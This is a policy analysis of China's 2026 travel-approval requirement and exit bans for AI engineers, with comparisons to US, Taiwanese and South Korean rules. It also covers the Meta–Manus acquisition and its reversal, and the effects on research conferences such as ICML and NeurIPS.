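The United States requires people with access to classified information, and those in other sensitive government positions, to submit an itinerary before private foreign travel and, in general, wait for approval. The rule comes from Security Executive Agent Directive 3, which took effect in 2017. Agency heads can relax it, and the Defense Department generally asks contractors' staff only to report their trips.

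An engineer with a clearance who flies to Vienna after her agency has refused the trip may lose the clearance, and probably her job with it, but the directive gives border officers no power to stop her. It has no special procedure for appealing the refusal, although she could challenge the loss of her clearance. She applied for access to secrets and can give it up. The directive does not cover researchers at US AI companies who have no clearance or sensitive government position.

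For most US engineers, the export rules matter more. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled source code to a Chinese colleague, or explains a controlled chip-making process to him, US law treats this as an export to China. Such a "deemed export" may need a licence. The rule doesn't cover published technology or sharing with US permanent residents. The engineer can travel to China freely, but she needs any required licence before she shares controlled technology there.

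Some US rules go further and limit Americans' work abroad. Since October 2022, US citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to support the production of certain advanced chips in China, even if they use no US technology. An American who works at a Chinese chip plant may have to quit, but the rule doesn't restrict her travel to China.

The US government can also revoke a passport on national-security grounds. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 1981, in the case of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's staff and sources abroad.

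### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who must comply | Is the list public? | Does the person agree to it? | Destinations | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: approval requirement for AI staff | People whom officials consider important, including at private companies; some relatives | No | No sign of consent | Apparently all foreign countries | None known |
| China: State Secrets Law | People in classified posts, and for a period afterwards | No, but they know their status | Signs a commitment on taking the post | All | None set out for a refused trip |
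| China: passport custody | Officials, state-company executives, many academics | Some employers publish the categories | Comes with the job | All, including Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan | None in Zhejiang Normal University's rules |
| Taiwan: core technologies | Staff on mostly government-funded projects, and for three years afterwards | Technologies: yes. Names: no, but staff get notice | No separate consent; follows from the project | Mainland China, including transit | Administrative appeal, then court |
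| South Korea: core and strategic technologies | Companies and staff with listed technologies; designated specialists | Technologies: yes | Specialists sign contracts | No approval needed for trips | Objection to the ministry or court action |
| US: security clearances | People with access to secrets or in sensitive posts | No, but they know their status | Applies for the clearance or post | Foreign countries, with small exceptions | None specific to trips; possible if the clearance is lost |
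| US: deemed exports | Anyone who shares controlled technology with foreigners | Technologies: yes | Not applicable | No limit on travel | Possible if a licence is refused |

China, like Taiwan and the United States, asks people with sensitive knowledge to get permission before they travel. Even approval for every trip is routine by Chinese standards. The Chinese authorities have also kept their criteria secret before. Human Rights Watch found that passport offices demand extra papers and approvals from residents of places that officials associate with online fraud or illegal emigration, and no list of these places is public.

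China's requirement is unusual in how officials choose the AI engineers it covers. In the other systems, people need permission to travel because they took a classified or state job or joined a publicly funded project. A DeepSeek researcher may need approval without having done any of these things, because officials consider her work important. Taiwan's rule is the most similar, since it can cover the staff of private companies, but it applies only to publicly funded work and to travel to one destination.

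It is also unclear how an AI engineer could get off China's list, since nobody has reported a way to do so. A professor at Zhejiang Normal University can resign and an American can give up her clearance, though either might lose a lot by doing so. Taiwan's requirement ends after three years. The extension to spouses and children is unusual too, since none of the foreign rules in the table requires someone to ask permission because of a relative's job. China's older limits on nuclear scientists' families are a precedent for it.

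### The right to leave one's country

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. Governments may restrict this right to protect national security, among other aims. But a restriction must have a basis in law, be necessary for its aim, and be proportionate, meaning that the government should choose the least restrictive measure that works. Human Rights Watch adds that a government must specify how a person's departure would threaten national security.

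It is hard to show that the approval requirement meets the first condition, because no one outside the government can read the rule. The State Secrets Law is at least public, but the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, wrote in 1999 that a state may not stop someone from leaving merely because the person holds state secrets. Under this standard, officials would need a reason specific to the engineer and probably to the trip. They would find it hard to justify refusing a trip to Vienna for a talk about a published paper, but might more easily justify refusing one for a job interview at a foreign chip company.

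China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, so it is not bound by Article 12 as a party, although a country that has signed a treaty should not act to defeat its purpose. An engineer on the approval list also cannot complain to the committee, because China has not accepted the committee's power to hear complaints from individuals.

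## Why did Beijing extend controls to private AI companies?

The Chinese government has never publicly acknowledged the approval requirement, so it has never given a reason for it. The best evidence of its motives, which comes from Bloomberg's sources, officials' statements about related rules, and the order of events, suggests that officials fear technology leaks and extended the controls to private companies because most of China's best AI engineers now work there. Several news reports also mention Meta's purchase of the startup Manus, which may have made officials act sooner, though nobody has shown that it did.

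### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research with little human input. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing in 2022 and launched Manus in March 2025, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* ("Manus raises $500 million after takeover turmoil; exit restrictions on founder Xiao Hong lifted"). The agent quickly became popular in China and Silicon Valley, and the US venture-capital firm Benchmark invested in the company.

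In July 2025 Butterfly Effect moved its headquarters to Singapore. Chinese companies often do this to distance themselves from their country of origin, a practice commonly known as "Singapore-washing" (Fortune, 2026). The company also drastically cut its team in China and stopped offering its service there, according to media reports cited in *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

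Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus. Reuters put the price at about $2 billion, though the companies did not publish the terms. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta planned to bring roughly 100 employees into its AI organisation. The deal closed within days, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

Chinese officials objected that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. The Commerce Ministry announced an assessment of the deal on 8 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*.

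In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, summoned Manus chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao to Beijing. Both men lived in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign-investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, the Financial Times reported on 25 March, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. They could still travel within the country, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*. Meta said its Manus deal fully complied with the law.

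When asked about the report the next day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026). He neither confirmed nor denied the bans, and no authority has published a legal basis for them. According to Fortune, China routinely bars people from leaving when they may face an investigation, so such bans would not have been unusual.

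On 27 April the NDRC announced that its office for security reviews of foreign investment had prohibited the acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to revoke it. The one-sentence announcement, in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), does not name Meta, as the Associated Press noted (Michigan Public, 2026), and does not specify which technology or whose knowledge the office wanted to protect. Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that this is probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under review rules that took effect in 2021.

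The deal was hard to undo because Manus staff had already moved into Meta's Singapore offices, investors had received their money, and Meta had built the technology into its own systems. Beijing gave the parties several weeks to restore all Chinese assets and remove any transferred data and technology from Meta's systems, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*. The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reported that Meta cut Manus employees off from its internal data at the start of June.

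Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again, after Tencent, HSG and other investors bought its shares back from Meta. On 8 October it announced that it had raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion. Its overseas headquarters are still in Singapore, but the 17 jobs it advertised that day were all in Beijing. It will not start the process of listing in Hong Kong before 2027, according to a source in AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

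RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026) ("Beijing to lift travel ban on AI company founders") cites an August Financial Times report that Beijing planned to lift the founders' travel bans after the company cancelled the sale. Lianhe Zaobao reported on 8 October, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that both men were free of the restrictions and that Xiao had been in Singapore on 28 September. His ban therefore lasted less than seven months.

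The travel bans on Xiao and Ji look like a way to keep the founders available, or under pressure, until Meta gave the company back. If officials had mainly wanted to keep the two men's knowledge in China, they would have had little reason to lift the bans, since Xiao and Ji knew as much about AI agents in September as they had in March. It is not known whether either man is now on the approval list. If Xiao is, officials presumably approved his trip to Singapore.

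### The reasons officials give

The government has given mostly general reasons for several published measures that affect engineers. Under Article 1, Order 841 aims to keep exit and entry administration orderly and to protect travellers' rights and "national sovereignty, security, and development interests". "Development interests" is a standard official phrase that broadly means economic and technological progress.

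Officials used almost the same words about Order 837, the regulation on outbound investment. They added that the older ministry-level rules no longer meet the country's needs because geopolitical risks have risen and international competition has become fiercer, according to Sinocism's translation of their published answers, *Ministry of Justice, NDRC, and MOFCOM Officials Answer Reporters' Questions* (2026).

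The phrase is broad enough to cover both visa fraud and factories in Vietnam, so it does little to explain why officials want to control AI engineers' travel. In July, officials referred more specifically to illegal transfers of technology, but that does not explain why engineers who have broken no rule should need approval.

The draft export catalogue of 16 October 2026 gives more detail on what the government wants to protect. ChinaTalk groups the catalogue's AI entries by purpose. The entries on frontier models, AI chip design, memory chips and computing clusters seem mainly meant to protect intellectual property, and those on training data, cyber capabilities and minority languages seem mainly meant to protect state security. AI agents and detectors of AI-generated content fall somewhere in between. Chinese leaders treat these purposes as linked. In a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk,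 President Xi Jinping said that only strict protection of intellectual property could safeguard the core technologies China has developed itself.

The intellectual-property entries matter more to most engineers behind Qwen or DeepSeek, because they cover training methods and designs that an engineer can explain from memory. A government that wants to keep this knowledge from foreigners has some reason to care where these engineers go and whom they meet. Concern about misuse probably motivated the proposed ban on exporting technology for generating malicious code. That concern is a good reason to control the tool, but a much weaker reason to control the travel of someone who works on making chatbots cheaper to run.

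### Reasons that sources and outsiders suggest

Anonymous sources told Bloomberg in May that guarding against technology leaks remains a key policy goal, which is the closest thing to a stated reason for the approval requirement. According to The Straits Times, which carried the story, officials turned to private companies because much of China's top AI talent emerged after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, mostly at large technology companies and private startups.

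The shift of AI work to private companies would have left a gap in the older controls, which mostly depend on holding a state job or a classified post. An engineer who plans training runs at DeepSeek would generally have had neither. If officials believed that her knowledge mattered as much as a nuclear scientist's, they needed a different way to choose people, and a list based on importance provides one. The shift is better established than any other explanation because it does not depend on guessing what officials were thinking. It explains whom they chose but does little to explain why they acted in 2026.

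Beijing may also be responding to high pay abroad. Tom's Hardware connects the approval requirement with Meta's attempts to hire from other companies, which included bonuses of $100 million. One founder said that Meta had offered more than $1 billion over four years. The outlet infers that Beijing is protecting its interests against such offers. That is plausible, but the outlet does not attribute the inference to any official or report that any of these offers went to someone working in China.

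Buying a company can also be a way of hiring its staff. Meta paid about $2 billion for a company with roughly 100 employees, or about $20 million per employee, though the price also covered a product and paying customers. The founders' place in the deal seems to have mattered to the negotiators, since, according to the Wall Street Journal report, talks before the prohibition covered possible concessions, including the founders' departure.

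Requiring prior approval could stop an engineer from flying out to start a job at a US company, and it would let officials ask why she wants to go, although a recruiter could still make her an offer by video call. The requirement fits a fear of recruitment quite well, but it also fits a fear of careless talk at conferences, so it does not show which worried officials more.

Officials may also fear that a foreign government could detain a traveller, one of the worries behind their earlier travel advice. That fear explains advice against visiting the United States and its allies better than a requirement that applies to overseas travel in general. An engineer on holiday in Thailand faces some risk of arrest at the US government's request, but surely less than one visiting San Francisco.

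Beijing may have extended the controls to some families because of the same fear, or because it hopes executives will return from their trips if their spouses and children stay in China.

### Where the travel limits fit among the 2026 measures

The approval requirement was one of many Chinese controls on technology, money and people in 2026. The table lists the main ones by date. For some, the government published nothing, so the table gives the date of a news report.

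| Date in 2026 | Measure | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Commerce Ministry announces its assessment of the Manus deal | Meta and Manus |
| Between January and May | First notices of the approval requirement; Bloomberg reports it on 26 May | People on the approval list |
| March | Reported exit bans in the Manus case | Two co-founders |
| Before 27 April | Reported limits on US investment | Major technology companies, including ByteDance and Moonshot AI |
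| April | Two decrees on supply-chain security | Among others, staff of foreign companies that help enforce sanctions on China |
| 27 April | Order to undo the Manus deal | Meta and Manus |
| 1 July | Order 837 takes effect | Chinese investors abroad |
| 15 September | Order 841 takes effect | Citizens who have broken export or technology-trade rules, among others |
| 28 September | Bloomberg reports that the approval requirement covers some relatives | Families of certain AI and chip executives |
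| 16 October | Draft export catalogue; interim registration begins | Exporters of 40 technologies |
| 1 December | NDRC's new outbound-investment rules take effect | Chinese investors abroad |

The limits on US investment resemble the travel approval requirement most closely. Officials barred major technology companies, including TikTok's owner ByteDance and the model developer Moonshot AI, from taking American capital without approval, according to The Straits Times' *Manus weighs raising $1.3b to unwind Meta takeover*, a Bloomberg story from May. They also clamped down on Chinese companies registered offshore that wanted to list in Hong Kong. Much like an engineer on the approval list, a company seeking American capital must ask permission, and no published rule sets out how officials decide.

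The NDRC disputes part of this account. Deng's *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’* quotes its spokesperson, Li Chao, as saying the government had "never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment". Read literally, the statement is compatible with Bloomberg's report, because requiring companies to seek approval for foreign investment is different from requiring them to refuse it. How much the difference matters depends on how often officials grant approval.

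The April decrees have a different purpose. They let the authorities impose exit bans on employees of foreign companies involved in enforcing foreign sanctions against China, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They took effect immediately and without warning. A manager in the Shanghai office of a US chip supplier might now risk an exit ban for cutting off a Chinese customer to comply with US sanctions, even if she knows nothing about how to build a chip. The decrees are a response to pressure from abroad, so they are poor evidence that Beijing wants to keep its own engineers at home. But they do show that the government was making wider use of exit bans months before it published Order 841.

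Several bodies issued these measures, and no published document presents them as a single plan. Dylan Loh, a political scientist at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, describes the Manus decision in NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026) as a signal that Beijing will examine strategic fields such as AI more closely to prevent leaks of talent, technology, data and capital. The measures that followed the decision fit that aim well, as do some that came before it.

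### Did the Manus case lead to the travel limits?

Bloomberg's sources said that the plan to restrict AI staff "isn't necessarily linked to the Manus saga". Tom's Hardware went further and said the two are not directly related, but Bloomberg's sources had left the question open. They may not have known, or Manus may have been one reason among several. Bloomberg did describe the limits on US investment as part of the fallout from the Manus deal.

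Concern about leaks from private AI companies predates Meta's purchase of Manus. The official travel advice dates from 2024, and DeepSeek's own restrictions were reported in March 2025, the month Manus launched its agent and nine months before Meta announced the purchase.

The move from advice and reporting to prior approval for a wider group seems to be new in 2026. It apparently came after Meta's announcement. But if officials sent the first notices in January, they acted before the reported exit bans and well before the order to undo the deal, and had probably started drawing up the list in 2025. If they sent them in May, they had already been considering the Manus case for months. Even then, the sequence alone would not prove a connection, because US companies were also making very large pay offers and Chinese models had become more important in the meantime.

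A better argument for a link is that the Manus case exposed weaknesses that prior approval could address. Key staff moved to Singapore in 2025, and the authorities objected only after Meta had announced the purchase. The exit bans on Xiao and Ji worked only because the two men came to Beijing when the NDRC summoned them. Prior approval applies while the engineer is still in China and before anyone has announced a deal.

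The order to undo the sale also cannot erase everything Meta's engineers learned from sharing offices with Manus staff for months, even if Meta deletes Manus's code and returns the company. An official could easily conclude from this that it is better to control people before they leave, so it is reasonable to suspect that Manus influenced the travel limits. However, there is no evidence that any official drew this lesson.

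The Manus case is also an odd model for restrictions at DeepSeek and Alibaba. Manus has no large model of its own, as Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Lianhe Zaobao, and its value lies in making existing frontier models more useful and cheaper. Its staff would know little about the training methods that make Alibaba's Qwen engineers worth monitoring. Stefanie Kam, a researcher at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, added that Beijing objected to the American buyer, not to Manus's business. The approval requirement, by contrast, applies to people whether or not a foreign buyer is involved.

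Manus's influence is much easier to see in the rules on deals. ChinaTalk writes that October's duty to register foreign takeovers of listed technology effectively codifies the Manus case, and that under the proposed rules a company could not escape Chinese jurisdiction by moving its registration abroad. Reuters similarly described Order 837's limits on sending staff abroad as targeting the kind of move Manus made. But Premier Li Qiang signed Order 837 on 5 May, eight days after the NDRC blocked the deal, and officials can hardly have drafted a whole State Council regulation in that time. They may have had Manus in mind since January, or added a few clauses to a text they were already writing.

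By the autumn, the travel limits were developing separately from the Manus case. Bloomberg reported on 28 September that the limits had been extended to families, four weeks after Manus became independent again. That day, Xiao Hong was in Singapore to launch the new version of his agent.

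## What has changed for travellers, companies and research meetings?

By early December 2026, no exit ban imposed on the technology ground of Order 841 had become public, and nobody had publicly named an AI researcher who was refused a trip. The observed effects are milder. Chinese travellers worried, law firms told companies to prepare staff for trips, and Taiwan warned its people. Most accounts of larger effects on companies and research are still predictions.

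### Why cases would be hard to see

Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told the news agency AFP that outsiders would learn how China uses its wide powers only once there were cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Outsiders might not hear of those cases, because the Commerce Ministry can sometimes keep a ban secret even from the banned person. An engineer who isn't planning a trip may not find out about a ban for years.

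Exit bans imposed by courts are easier to count than bans on the technology ground, which come from a ministry and produce no verdict unless the banned person sues. In *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules*, the Globe and Mail story from August, the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders put the number of court verdicts imposing exit bans in 2025 at about 136,000 and found that the use of such restrictions had risen tenfold in five years.

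Some bans become known because a foreign company is involved, as in the Manus case. *Open Doors, Tighter Controls*, an essay by the Taiwanese scholar Chien-Fu Chen for the Japanese research institute GRICI, reports that the US bank Wells Fargo suspended staff travel to China in 2025 after the authorities stopped one of its managing directors, Chenyue Mao, from leaving. The authorities later said she had to cooperate with a criminal investigation, and lifted the ban that September. A ban on an engineer at a Hangzhou startup could more easily go unreported, because the engineer has no foreign employer whose change of travel policy would attract reporters.

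The authorities publicise some cases themselves, but often late. According to Asia Times (2026), the Ministry of State Security gave details in April 2026 of a 2023 case in which a rare-earth company manager was jailed for eleven and a half years for leaking state secrets. If the Commerce Ministry waited as long, an exit ban imposed in October 2026 might not become public until 2029.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that the ministry has not used the technology ground widely. Bloomberg learned of the notices about family travel soon after officials began giving them, so a wave of bans on engineers at well-known companies would probably have reached reporters too, but a handful might not have. The ministry has also had less than three months to find violations and decide on bans.

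Chong pointed to Min Zin, a US citizen and political analyst whom Chinese authorities detained in June, as a reminder of how many people China could keep from leaving. But Min Zin's case is not an example of the technology ground, because he is a foreigner and was detained on national-security accusations three months before Order 841 took effect.

The official assurance in September that ordinary travel would continue as usual covered only the published rules, not the approval list.

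### Public worry in August and September

Miles Zheng, who lives in Beijing, told the Globe and Mail that he had felt no panic until his social media filled with warnings about 15 September. Another Beijing resident, Xin Rui, said many of her colleagues were discussing whether to apply for new passports before the rules took effect. They worried that documents would become hard to get without explanation. A few interviews cannot show how common this worry was, but officials thought the online claims were widespread enough to need a response.

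An employee of a Beijing immigration agency also told the newspaper that enquiries about New Zealand had risen sharply. This is poor evidence that Order 841 had an effect, because she said the rise began when New Zealand expanded its visa for wealthy investors.

In an August editorial, the state newspaper Global Times accused foreign media of picking out phrases about dissuading travellers and restricting departure, and said the rules merely streamlined and refined existing ones. But the Globe and Mail found that the combination of ordinary travel warnings with national security and trade alarmed people most. The rules also followed an official campaign against travel to Japan.

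That campaign shows how much officials can reduce travel without banning it. In November 2025, during a diplomatic dispute, China advised its citizens to avoid Japan. About 2.06 million tourists from mainland China still visited Japan in the first half of 2026, or roughly 340,000 a month, but that was 56.4% fewer than a year earlier, according to Japanese figures in Asia Times. When some Chinese travel agencies planned to resume selling package tours in mid-2026, the government quickly stopped them. Similar advice might matter more than Order 841 to an AI engineer who is not on the approval list, since a manager may cancel a trip that officials discourage.

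Chinese commentators did not all see AI as the main target. A columnist in Shandong who writes as "Xinghe Duke" pointed to engineers who know electrolyte formulas, advanced solar cells or rare-earth separation. He said foreign companies had avoided export controls by hiring such people to build copies of Chinese factories in Vietnam, India or Mexico, and that the regulation had now stopped this. He overstates the case, because taking a job in Vietnam is not itself an export violation.

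Some rare-earth staff already faced stricter controls. Asia Times reports that the authorities have piloted several measures in parts of China since June 2025, after state media reported resignations by senior executives at state-owned producers:

- staff may not work for similar companies abroad for three years after leaving;
- documents sent from internal networks carry digital watermarks that trigger an alert if someone finds them overseas;
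- employees in key posts must tell the Communist Party organisation in advance if their children plan to study abroad;
- relatives of core personnel must apply well in advance before travelling abroad.

The last measure resembles the family requirement that Bloomberg reported for AI and chip executives in September 2026. Nobody has reported the other three at private AI companies, though the government could copy them if it wanted to tighten the approval requirement.

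### What companies are advised to do

DLA Piper was among the law firms that advised companies before the regulation took effect. Zhou recommended that companies working with controlled technology brief relevant staff on exit rules and export controls before they travel to or from China. The briefing should cover the specific technologies the company handles, because a general warning about secrets does little to help an engineer decide what she can say in a meeting.

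Suppose a Japanese chip-equipment maker wants to send a Chinese engineer from its Shanghai subsidiary to Osaka for two weeks. Before she leaves, the company should work out whether anything she will explain there needs an export licence, even though she will be talking to colleagues. It would also be sensible to write down what she plans to share and which parts are already public. If the Commerce Ministry later asked about the trip, this record could help show that she followed the rules, but it would also be evidence against her if she had not.

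Zhou also advised companies to review visa applications for accuracy and to check that any agency handling them has registered with the authorities. Agencies operating before 15 September have 90 days to register, until about 14 December. New agencies have 15 days from their founding. Foreign companies may not provide these services inside China, but foreign-owned companies lawfully set up there may.

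For companies that export technology, the interim registration requirement of October 2026 is a more definite change than any travel rule, but the law firm Akin noted on 20 November in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that the technologies and activities it covers remained unsettled. Under the Commerce Ministry's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) ("Announcement No. 48"), a company can put several technologies on one form if it exports them to the same recipient at the same time, and otherwise generally has to file separately. The form is fairly simple, but it is harder to decide whether a two-week visit by an engineer has to be registered.

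### Foreign firms with Chinese staff

On the day Order 841 took effect, the Japanese news agency Kyodo reported that businesses were considerably worried about the rules. According to RYT9's version of the report, the rules also covered Chinese citizens who work for foreign private companies, and it was unclear how officials would enforce them.

Article 4 does not exempt Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies. An engineer at a foreign company's Shanghai office may have more opportunities to break an export rule than one at a domestic company, because she talks to colleagues abroad every day.

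In August, CISTEC, the Japanese trade-security centre, pointed out to exporters that the officers can ask for electronic data and that an exit ban could come without notice. It also noted a provision under which China may refuse visas or entry to foreigners on its sanctions lists. CISTEC thinks this mainly confirms powers that China already had.

GRICI predicts that companies will hold more meetings in third countries, give travellers special devices that hold little data, and move sensitive work to places such as Tokyo or Singapore. It also expects universities to reduce fieldwork in China. These are reasonable precautions, and in 2025 Wells Fargo changed its travel policy after a single exit ban. But neither GRICI nor Kyodo names a company that has changed its travel policy because of Order 841.

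Some Japanese caution has other causes. GRICI cites government figures showing that China detained 17 Japanese nationals on national-security charges between May 2015 and the end of 2024, and was still holding five of them then. A Japanese firm that moves a meeting from Shanghai to Singapore may be responding to those detentions rather than to limits on its Chinese engineers' right to leave.

### Taiwan's warning

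The day before the regulation took effect, Taiwan's government warned its people to take extra care when visiting China. Reuters reported that Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of the Mainland Affairs Council, which makes Taiwan's China policy, was particularly concerned about the new language on export control. According to RYT9, the council saw Taiwanese businesspeople in China and people in the technology and semiconductor industries as especially at risk, because China might decide on its own that they could harm its national interests and stop them from going home.

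The warning rests on how Beijing classifies Taiwanese people. Article 4 applies to "Chinese citizens", and Chinese rules on travel across the Taiwan Strait define residents of Taiwan as Chinese citizens living in the Taiwan region. Taiwan's law treats them as citizens of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name. GRICI notes that Order 841 does not specify whether its exit bans apply to Taiwanese people. If Chinese officials think the bans do apply, a Taiwanese engineer barred from leaving Shanghai would have little diplomatic help, because Taiwan has no embassy or consulate in mainland China.

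The technology ground creates less risk for some of these engineers than the warning suggests. A chip engineer from Hsinchu who visits Shanghai on holiday mostly knows Taiwanese technology, and taking that knowledge home is not an export of technology from China. The older national-security ground in the 2013 law matters more for her. But a colleague who works at a plant in Nanjing and sends its restricted process data to Taiwan without a licence may have broken a Chinese export rule.

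Taiwan already requires some staff on publicly funded core-technology projects to get approval before they visit the mainland. These engineers may therefore need Taipei's permission to enter China, and Beijing could then ban them from leaving if they worked with Chinese technology there. No public case shows China using Order 841 to keep a Taiwanese engineer from going home.

### Chinese companies at ICML in Seoul

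The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), held in Seoul from 6 to 11 July, was the first major test of scientific exchange after Bloomberg's May report. Because South Korea is a US ally, the 2025 travel advice would have discouraged AI executives from going unless they had to. But *ICML 2026现场直击* ("ICML 2026 live"), a report from the venue by the Chinese technology site Leiphone, described the presence of Chinese AI companies and institutes as perhaps their most concentrated yet at an international conference.

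| Company | Sponsor level | Presence in Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Platinum | More than 170 accepted papers; authors explained their work at the stand |
| ByteDance | Platinum | More than ten authors from teams around the world due to speak at a recruiting event |
| Xiaomi | Platinum | Luo Fuli, head of its MiMo model team, gave a talk |
| Tencent | Silver | More than 50 accepted papers; researchers discussed them at the stand |
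| Huawei | Silver | Senior technical experts and developers |
| Meituan | Silver | Technical experts from the team behind its LongCat model |

Luo's talk is the most informative example. She leads a team that builds large models and spoke about how Xiaomi designs and trains them, so she seems close to the kind of person officials might put on the approval list. Either she was not on the list in July, or officials let her travel. Both possibilities count against the idea that all leading AI researchers at private companies have to stay in China.

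The rest of the table is harder to interpret. Alibaba and ByteDance employ researchers outside China, who could attend without travelling from China. The approval list may also be so short that Alibaba could staff its stand with people who aren't on the list. Leiphone did not list DeepSeek among the sponsors, but a small company can send authors to a conference without paying for a stand.

ICML (2026) counted 20,456 people attending in person and 2,333 online when the conference opened. That was roughly twice the previous record of 10,806, set in 2020, when the conference was entirely online. ICML gave no breakdown by country, so these figures would not show whether, for example, 50 Chinese engineers had stayed at home because officials refused their requests to travel.

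About 10% of participants attended online, compared with less than 5% in 2025 and 13% in 2023. Limited space probably explains part of the increase since 2025. In-person places sold out for the first time, although the organisers held some back for authors who had not yet registered.

Authors did not have to travel to Seoul to publish. If they stayed away, ICML (2026) required at least one online registration, which was exempt from the cap. An engineer who needs approval to travel could therefore publish a paper and let a co-author discuss it in Seoul. She would still miss the conversations at the venue, which officials may want to prevent.

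Bloomberg warned in May that the restrictions could make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit and keep staff. Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi all planned dinners in Seoul for potential recruits on the evening of 8 July. Leiphone cautioned that it would take time to see how many researchers joined the companies.

### NeurIPS and the other reasons to stay away

The other large conference, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), opens in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December. NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page gives no attendance figures yet. Any fall in Chinese attendance will be difficult to attribute to the approval requirement, because a separate dispute began two months before Bloomberg reported the requirement.

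On 23 March the organisers published a handbook that linked to a broad US database of sanctioned entities, implying that researchers from companies such as Huawei and SenseTime could not submit papers. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the organisers reversed this four days later and apologised. They had meant to exclude only people and groups on a narrower list, which they said was aimed at drug traffickers and terrorists. They blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers.

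By then Chinese science bodies had reacted. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science professionals, stopped accepting applications to fund scholars' attendance at NeurIPS, according to its *Statement* (2026). It redirected the money to conferences in China and to international ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights. It would also no longer count NeurIPS papers as qualifying work in its funding programmes, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026). The China Computer Federation joined the call for a boycott, and some Chinese scientists refused to help review papers. The Wire China found that the backlash was still going on in April.

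China could lose a large presence at research meetings. At NeurIPS 2025 it overtook the United States in papers presented, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor, according to an analysis by AI World cited in The Wire China. The boycott should affect university researchers most, since many rely on grants to travel. Alibaba can pay for its own engineers' flights, so a sharp fall in attendance among company researchers alone would more likely be due to the approval requirement. However, a company might also stay away to avoid offending the Chinese science bodies.

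Visa problems are another possible cause of absences. NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2026* says that host governments make entry decisions. If the United States refuses a Chinese researcher a visa for Atlanta, the researcher would still need an Australian or French visa to attend elsewhere. Some researchers may prefer to avoid the United States even if they can get a visa. A speaker's absence from a panel does not show which of these reasons caused it.

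### Meetings in China and AI safety talks

If foreign travel becomes difficult, organisers could bring more conferences to China. Hong Kong might not solve the problem, since officials may require approval for trips there too. CogInfoCom, a conference on AI and cognitive science, met in Hong Kong from 12 to 15 October. The Standard's *CUHK co-hosts International AI Conference CogInfoCom debuts in HK* (2026) calls it the series' first meeting in China but does not attribute the location to the travel limits. The conference has moved around Europe and Asia since 2010.

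ICML does not show a turn towards meetings in China. It had no official satellite meetings in 2026, so authors who could not go to Seoul had no official alternative in China. The science association's decision to redirect travel money is better evidence of such a turn, but the association was responding to the sanctions dispute, not to the approval requirement.

Official contacts on AI safety have continued. In September, Hindustan Times' *Spouses, children of key Chinese AI talent will need permission* linked to its report that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. Diplomats can run such a channel without anyone from DeepSeek leaving China. The approval requirement could matter more for informal safety meetings, where a researcher who has trained a model can answer questions that a diplomat cannot.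 It is unclear whether anyone on the list has missed such a meeting since May because officials refused permission.

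## Will the limits keep know-how in China?

Prior approval will probably slow the loss of some unpublished know-how by making it harder for the few people who hold much of it to move abroad. It will do less to stop knowledge from leaving in papers, files or calls, and it may deter researchers who would otherwise have returned to China. Nobody can measure these effects yet, because the best data on where AI researchers work end in 2025 and Bloomberg first reported the requirement in May 2026.

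Exit bans under Order 841 are a weaker way to keep know-how in China, because a ministry can impose one on technology grounds only after a breach, when the code or method may already be abroad. A ban can still prevent another leak, and the threat of a ban may deter people from leaking in the first place.

### Why the limits could work

The case for the limits rests largely on tacit knowledge. The sociologist Harry Collins gave a classic example in *The TEA Set* (1974), a study of laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. No laboratory succeeded using written sources alone, and those that did succeed had contact with people who already had a working laser. Tacit knowledge probably matters less in training a language model, since much of the method is written in code, but the code does not record everything an experienced engineer knows.

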